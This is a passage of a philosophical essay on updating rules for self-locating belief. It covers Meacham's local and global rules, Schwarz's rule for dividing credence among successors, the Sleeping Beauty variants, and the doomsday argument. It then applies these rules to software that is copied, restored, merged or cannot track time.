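Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, gives a counterexample that doesn't involve fission or brains in vats. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with no memory on Tuesday of the day before. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which day it is. If she sees heads, the 2008 rule excludes only the world in which both coins landed tails. The other three worlds get 1/3 each, so her credence that the coins match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same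 happens if she sees tails. If the researchers then tell her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2, whichever day they name. She can foresee this second change while she is awake, and she loses no memories before it that could excuse it.

The local rule avoids the problem in a fission version of the case, where each of the two successors sees a different coin. The rule divides each world's 1/4 equally between two positions, giving each position 1/8. Four positions involve seeing heads, and two of them are in the world where both coins landed heads, so the credence in a match stays at 1/2. Conitzer describes a similar solution for halfers, in which Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in the actual world. But this method makes what she should believe on seeing heads depend on whether the researchers would have woken her to see tails. If they wake her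 only on days when that day's coin landed heads, it gives 1/3 to a match. Thirders assign 1/2 to a match in both versions.

The problem is realistic for anyone who takes the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics seriously, because on that interpretation every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe. Schwarz considers someone who gives the interpretation a credence of 1/2 and makes a measurement on a particle with two equally likely outcomes. Either outcome rules out half of the non-branching worlds and none of the branching ones, so a rule like Meacham's 2008 rule raises her credence in Everett to 2/3. Each further measurement doubles the odds, so after ten measurements they would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of Everett, whatever she had observed.

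### A correction to the local rule

Meacham's diagrams for the local rule give the right answer in the black room, but the printed formula does not. The formula first conditions on the claim that you will have *a* successor with the evidence in question, and then rescales. Someone who is about to split will have one successor who sees black walls and another who sees white walls. The claim is true of her for either color, so the formula never eliminates her white-room successor.

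When you see black walls, the formula keeps your earlier credences of 1/4 in heads with a black room and 1/2 in tails, which normalize to 1/3 and 2/3. Both tails successors inherit the 2/3, and the local scaling halves it to 1/3 each. So while looking at black walls, you have credence 1/3 that you are in the white room, and your credence in heads is 1/3 instead of 1/2. The printed global formula has the same fault and gives 2/5 to the white room and 1/5 to heads. Schwarz pointed out the error in the local formula in a 2015 footnote and reports that Meacham agrees with the correction.

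The corrected rule conditions last:

1. **Shift.** Give each successor position the credence you had in its predecessor.
2. **Rescale within each world.** Multiply the shifted credences in world W by cr(W) and divide by their sum, so that they add up to your old credence in W.
3. **Condition on the evidence.** Discard the positions it excludes and scale up the rest by a common factor.

A similar slip undermines the proof in Meacham's appendix that the local rule satisfies the Learning Principle. The proof presents your old credence as a weighted average of your possible new ones. The weight for each piece of evidence is your earlier credence that you would have a successor who gets it. In the black and white room, that credence is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 for black walls and also 3/4 for white walls. The weights sum to 3/2 rather than 1, so the result isn't an average.

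For the corrected rule a shorter proof works. Step 2 gives every world back its old credence, so it also preserves your credence in any claim A about the world. Each position comes with exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence E₁, E₂ and so on. Therefore:

old cr(A) = Σᵢ rescaled cr(Eᵢ) × new cr(A, on learning Eᵢ)

These weights do sum to 1, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. If someone may die, her stand-in counts as one more position with its own evidence. The proof needs A to be about the world because step 2 may shift credence within a world.

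### Three planets

Schwarz's objection to the corrected rule is based on that movement. Suppose a single universe contains three people who might be you, on planets X, Y and Z, and you give each a credence of 1/3. The person on Y is about to learn that it is Monday, and the person on Z that it is Tuesday. The person on X will split, and one successor will learn that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday.

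After the shift, four positions have 1/3 each. All four are in the same world, so the local rule scales them to 1/4 each. Two of them are on X, so your credence in being on X rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If you then learn that it is Monday, one position on X and one on Y remain, and the credence stays at 1/2. The same is true if you learn that it is Tuesday. You could therefore have predicted the increase whatever you were going to learn.

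This case has the same structure as the black and white room, with planets in place of worlds. The Learning Principle doesn't rule it out, because "I am on planet X" is a self-locating belief and the principle exempts those. But Meacham's reason for the exemption doesn't apply here. Beliefs about the time have to change because the time changes, whereas anyone on X will have successors who are also on X. Schwarz's own requirement does cover the case, because it prohibits rules that are guaranteed to make you more confident of a belief that is certain to keep its truth value.

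Schwarz's remedy is to divide a predecessor's credence among her successors instead of giving each of them the full amount and scaling down later: "you can't bequeath more than you own". If τ(v, w) is the share of position v's credence that goes to position w, and the shares from each v sum to 1, then:

shifted cr(w) = Σᵥ cr(v) × τ(v, w)

You then condition on the evidence as before. With an even division, the two successors on X get 1/6 each, while those on Y and Z get 1/3 each. On Monday you compare 1/6 with 1/3, and your credence in being on X is still 1/3. In fission Sleeping Beauty and the black and white room, where each world contains only one person you might be beforehand, the results are the same as under the corrected local rule.

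The shares need not be equal. Schwarz wants to allow for successors who continue the original to different degrees, and for Everettian branches, to which physics assigns unequal weights. If two equally credible hypotheses give an outcome branch weights of 0.2 and 0.6, and the shares follow the weights, seeing that outcome raises credence in the second hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Ordinary chances of 0.2 and 0.6 would have the same effect. Schwarz leaves open why the shares *should* follow the weights.

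The remedy conflicts with Elga's principle of equal credence for positions that lie in the same world and feel exactly alike. Ackermans (2024) uses the same principle in *Sleeping Beauty* to support the thirder's answer. In one example, a universe contains two duplicate planets with one of your possible selves on each, and only the person on the first planet splits. Schwarz's rule turns credences of 1/2 and 1/2 into 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although your evidence afterwards does not favour any of the three positions. The local rule would give 1/3 to each. Schwarz accepts the unequal result, and suggests that equal treatment may still be right for the priors a person starts with. Two rational people with the same priors and the same evidence could then disagree because they had reached that evidence by different routes.

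Ackermans mentions a reply that would soften the conflict. Perhaps the principle applies when you are unsure *when* you are, but not when you are unsure *who* you are. Schwarz would then give up nothing in the two-planets case. But the reply needs an independent reason for treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently, since you can lack equally good evidence in either.

### Whose bets, and whose accuracy?

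Thirders can object that Schwarz's rule exposes a believer and her successors, taken together, to a sure loss. Before the split, she accepts a deal that pays $10 on tails and costs $9 on heads. Afterwards, each successor is still 1/2 confident of heads and accepts a deal that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the two deals lose $1 overall. If it lands tails, two people take the second deal, so the total is $10 − $7 − $7, a loss of $4.

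Schwarz answers that the bets concern only the coin, so if they refuted this rule they would refute ordinary conditionalization too. He compares the successors to separate gamblers. Suppose A takes the first deal, and B and C each take the second. We then group A with one of the others after heads, or with both after tails. The group is bound to lose, but each gambler was right to accept a favourable bet. A successor who cared about the joint winnings, and expected her twin to choose as she did, could refuse the second deal without changing her credence in heads, because the deal would be worth (1/2 × $8) − (1/2 × $14), or −$3, to her.

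How we count winnings also affects the case against the 2008 rule. In the Everett example, someone who follows that rule would first take a fair bet that wins $3 if the interpretation is false and loses $3 if it is true. After the measurement, she would take a bet that wins $2 if the interpretation is true and loses $4 if it is false. Along any single branch, she loses $1 whether or not the interpretation is true. But if we add up both branches, she gains $1 if it is true, so she no longer faces a sure loss. A critic who uses these bets against the 2008 rule therefore can't consistently add up successors' winnings when testing Schwarz's rule.

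The same choice arises when measuring accuracy, where adding over successors favours 1/3 and averaging favours 1/2, as with Beauty's wakings. Schwarz further objects that adding implies that a group of people who share a mistaken belief would get closer to the truth whenever one of them left.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a general result that favors thirders. A thirder who considers only what her present act causes will maximize her expected total payout whenever that total is the sum of separate payouts from each waking, while a halfer sometimes will not. But Conitzer doubts that payouts show which credences are correct, and gives a game in which mistaken credences pay better. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and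 $100 if three times. If she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right always gains her $100, so she presses it every time and gets $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left.

Conitzer then makes this game only 99% likely, with a 1% chance of another that pays $100 for each press of Left. Someone who had the two probabilities backwards would press Left throughout. By the true odds, their expected winnings would be $201, compared with $99 for someone who had the probabilities right. The total payout in this game is not simply the sum of separate payouts, so the game is not a counterexample to the theorem. But the theorem is relevant to fission only if the total is what matters. Beauty keeps the money from all her wakings, whereas after fission each person keeps only their own winnings.

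## What the rules imply for doomsday arguments and for artificial agents

The rules in Meacham's paper are relevant to both doomsday arguments and artificial agents. The paper discusses neither, so applying the rules to them goes beyond what Meacham claims. A doomsday argument depends on what you should believe when you learn which of many people you are, and a program that can be copied or reset may have several successors or none.

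### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise have thought. Its evidence is simply how many people were born before us. With round numbers it runs as follows:

1. Counting everyone who ever lives, humanity will total either 200 billion people or 200 trillion.
2. Before you consider your own place in the sequence, the two totals are equally likely.
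3. You should treat your birth rank as a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be.
4. Your rank is about 100 billion.

By premise 3, your chance of having any particular rank up to 200 billion is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. Your actual rank is 1,000 times as likely if the smaller total is correct. The odds on the smaller total therefore go from even to 1,000 to 1, and your credence in it rises from 1/2 to 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

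One reply changes premise 2. If more people exist, there are more people you could have been, so perhaps your existence is already evidence for the larger total. Philosophers call this the self-indication assumption. Weighting each total by its population gives the smaller one a credence of 1/1001 before you consider your rank. Learning your rank then multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, which makes the two totals equally likely.

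The same two patterns appear when someone tells Sleeping Beauty that it is Monday. The Lewisian halfer then favours heads, the outcome with fewer wakings, and the thirder considers heads and tails equally likely.

Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, defends both the halfer's answer and the doomsday argument, though he admits the argument is very counter-intuitive. His defence relies on a distinction between two ways of gaining a self-locating belief. Someone on a rollercoaster who knows that she will reach the top of the loop gains the belief "I am at the top" when she gets there. She was never uncertain about anything, so Bradley thinks her beliefs about the world should not change. But he thinks someone who is unsure where, when or who she is, and then finds out, should conditionalize as she would on any other evidence, which can change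 her beliefs about the world. Bradley counts learning which person you are as an example of the second kind.

Probably no one has been in that position. Before learning your rank, you would have to spread your credence over as many as 200 trillion ranks. By the time people hear of the argument, they already know roughly when they live. So the calculation starts from credences that nobody held, and its defender has to explain why it should start from those.

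Weighting by population also has a drawback, as a variant of Sleeping Beauty shows. Halpern (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, imagines a coin with a 99% chance of heads. Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and 9,900 times if it lands tails. If she is a thirder, she gives heads a weight of 0.99 and tails a weight of 0.01 × 9,900, or 99. On waking she is therefore 99% confident of tails, although she always knew that she would wake and began almost sure of heads.

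In the doomsday case, learning your rank among humans cancels the population weighting, but it doesn't always. Suppose two theories agree about humanity, but one adds a trillion distant planets, each with someone who has exactly your evidence. Population weighting favours that theory by about a trillion to one, and learning your rank doesn't reduce those odds.

### The same shift after fission

Meacham's local rule can produce a shift just as large if the two-room fission case is extended to n rooms. Heads still puts you in room 1, but tails now splits you into n people, who wake in rooms 1 to n. Before anyone sees a room number, the local rule leaves heads at 1/2 and gives each of the n tails positions 1/(2n). When you learn that you are in room 1:

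new cr(heads) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2n)) = n/(n + 1)

If n is 1,000, your credence in heads becomes 1000/1001. This matches the doomsday figure because tails produces 1,000 times as many people as heads. The global rule instead matches the population-weighted reply. It lowers your credence in heads to 1/1001 at the split, and learning that you are in room 1 raises it back to 1/2.

Schwarz's rule, which divides a person's credence among her successors, agrees with the local rule if the shares are equal. If the person in room 1 gets a share s of the original's credence in tails, her credence in heads is 1/(1 + s) once she learns the room number. With an equal share of 1/1000, her credence in heads is again 1000/1001. If she gets all of the original's credence in tails, because she alone counts as continuing the original, her credence in heads stays at 1/2. So the size of the shift depends on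 both the number of successors and how fully each one continues the original.

The Learning Principle doesn't require the shift. Suppose you see your room number as soon as you wake. In any room except the first, you know that the coin landed tails, so your credence in heads is 0. The principle requires only that your earlier credence of 1/2 lie between 0 and your credence in room 1, so your credence in room 1 can be anything from 1/2 to 1. The global rule gives 1/2, which is acceptable. It violates the principle only if you wake before you can see the number, because every successor's credence in heads is then 1/1001.

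Even in that slower version, the principle requires only that your credence in heads be 1/2 on waking. It allows that credence to stay at 1/2 when you learn that you are in room 1, as a double halfer would recommend. The shift toward heads comes from adding ordinary conditionalization, because learning that you are in the first room eliminates nearly all of the credence in tails that you had spread over 1,000 rooms.

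### Why the rules cannot settle the argument

In the fission case, someone existed before the split and had a credence of 1/2 in heads, but each of us starts without such a predecessor. Meacham holds that a sequential rule puts no constraint on someone who has no predecessor, so neither the local rule nor the global rule determines how a newborn should divide her credence between the two totals.

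If she later learns her rank, nobody splits at that moment, so both rules reduce to predecessor conditionalization, and the result depends on her starting credences. If she gave each total 1/2 and divided that evenly among its ranks, her credence in the smaller total becomes 1000/1001. If she weighted the totals by population, it becomes 1/2. The Learning Principle permits both starting points, because her initial credence in the smaller total lies between its possible later values. In the first case, 1/2 lies between 0 and 1000/1001, and in the second, 1/1001 lies between 0 and 1/2.

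The dispute is therefore about how much prior credence each total should get. Both sides can agree that, for any given total, every rank is equally likely.

Meacham's 2008 rule, which uses fixed priors, does give an answer. It starts by assigning each total a probability of 1/2 and changes this only when evidence rules out a whole world. Both worlds contain someone with a rank of 100 billion, so learning that this is your rank rules out neither, and each total keeps its probability of 1/2.

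But under this rule, no rank could support the smaller total. Any rank up to 200 billion leaves your credence in that total unchanged, and any higher rank reduces it to 0. The rule has a worse form of this fault in the black and white room, where seeing either colour lowers your credence in heads. Bradley defends ordinary conditionalization against this earlier view of Meacham's. But rejecting the 2008 rule doesn't establish the doomsday conclusion, because someone can conditionalize and still avoid that conclusion by weighting the totals by population.

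### Programs that move, forget and lose track of time

Schwarz points out that engineers and computer scientists have long handled changing positions with something like predecessor conditionalization's two steps, shifting and conditioning. For example, a robot in a corridor might have credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 that it is at the first, second or third door. When it moves one door along, it shifts those credences to the second, third and fourth doors. If its camera then rules out the fourth door, conditioning leaves it with credences of 5/9 for the second door and 4/9 for the third.

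Schwarz's formula for dividing credence among successors has the same form as the calculation for a robot that could end up in either of two places because its wheels may slip. But the robot ends up in only one of them, whereas fission leaves a successor in each.

Schwarz also describes fission as a design problem. Someone building intelligent amoebae that regularly divide would have to choose how their beliefs should change at each division so that they make the best use of what they have learned. The designer could choose this without deciding whether an amoeba survives division.

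Most programs don't divide, but many can't reliably track time. Halpern argues that forgetting is normal for both computers and people because their resources are limited, and that many systems have no clock shared by all their parts. Halpern attributes the trouble in Sleeping Beauty to the missing clock rather than the forgetting. Suppose an agent knows that an experiment will last one round if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, but doesn't notice time passing. During the experiment, it faces Beauty's three possibilities even though it has forgotten nothing.

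Halpern compares two ways of assigning probabilities to such an agent. One divides the probability of each possible history among the moments in it that the agent can't tell apart, which gives heads a probability of 1/2. The other gives each of these moments the full probability of its history, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which gives heads 1/3. The two methods agree whenever each history contains the same number of these moments. An agent that always knows the time has only one such moment in each history, so a reliable clock removes the disagreement. A clock wouldn't help simultaneous copies, which would need to know which copy they were.

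### Copying, restoring and merging

Copying a running program is a form of fission, and the program's designer has to decide how much of the original's credence each copy should inherit. The choice matters in Schwarz's example, where a man afraid that his lump is cancerous tries to escape the fear by having 100 copies of himself made, all with harmless lumps. If he divides his credence evenly among himself and the copies, he becomes at least 100/101 confident that his own lump is harmless, although making the copies told him nothing about his health.

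A program could do the same. Suppose it is 50% confident that its disk is sound and copies itself onto 100 machines whose disks are certainly sound. If every copy counts as a successor, the local rule raises its credence that "my disk is sound" to 1/2 + (1/2 × 100/101), or about 99.5%. The Learning Principle allows this because the belief is self-locating. The program's credence that the *original* machine's disk is sound stays at 50%.

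Whether this counts as wishful thinking depends on whose accuracy the designer cares about. At least 100 of the 101 programs have sound disks, so a credence of 99.5% is accurate for the group as a whole. If the designer gives the whole share to the program on the original machine, all 101 will be certain that they are on that machine, and 100 of them will be wrong. Since the programs are in the same state and have the same evidence, no updating rule can keep the original confident while making the copies doubtful. A visible serial number would solve the problem, because the program that learned it was the original would condition on that fact, and its credence that its disk was sound would return to 1/2.

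Restoring a saved state is closer to Sleeping Beauty. Suppose an operator saves a program on Sunday and runs it on Monday. If a coin lands tails, the operator restores the Sunday file and runs it again on Tuesday, and neither run can tell what day it is. If the agent is whatever runs on that machine, Tuesday's run continues Monday's, and Meacham's rule for forgetting allows a credence of 1/3 in heads. If continuity instead depends on the program's state, both runs continue the Sunday file, and the local rule gives 1/2. The second account seems more natural for software, because Tuesday's run starts from the Sunday file and keeps nothing from Monday's run.

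In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) argues that designers have to make such choices deliberately, because designers decide what a system remembers and where one agent ends and another begins. For instance, if a designer erases part of a system's memory before it serves a new user, we might regard the result as a new agent. On Meacham's view, that agent would have no predecessor, and its designer would have to supply its first credences.

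Conitzer also gives an engineering version of Sleeping Beauty. A car's software takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of doing so. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the software takes over, what probability should it assign to the driver being careful?

The software's credence can lead it to choose the worse correction, as payoffs from Conitzer's betting game show. Suppose a gentle correction is worth 3 with a careful driver and nothing with a careless one, while a firm correction is worth 2 with a careless driver and nothing with a careful one. If the software is 1/2 confident that the driver is careful, and counts only the effects of its present act, a gentle correction has an expected value of 1.5 and a firm one 1, so it chooses the gentle one. But careless drivers need two corrections,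 so a policy of firm corrections averages 2 per car, while a gentle policy averages only 1.5. At a credence of 1/3, a firm correction would have an expected value of 4/3 and a gentle one 1, so the software would correctly choose the firm one.

It would also choose correctly at a credence of 1/2 if it treated its present choice as evidence of what it does in the driver's other emergency. A firm correction would then be worth 1/2 × 4, or 2. Conitzer therefore suggests that the choice of belief rule may not matter in practice if designers pair it with the right decision rule. However, pairing a credence of 1/2 with this decision rule is less secure, because Conitzer has found other games in which agents who treat their choices as evidence accept a sure loss.

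Merging two programs is a case of fusion, and the designer should combine their records as well as their credences. Suppose two copies start out 50% confident that a server is faulty. Each runs an independent test that is three times as likely to raise an alarm if the server is faulty than if it isn't, and both tests raise an alarm. Each copy is now 75% confident. Meacham's rule for fusion gives the merged program a mixture of their credences, which is also 75%, but the two alarms together justify 90% confidence. The merged program reaches 90% if it starts with either copy's credence and treats the other copy's test record as new evidence.
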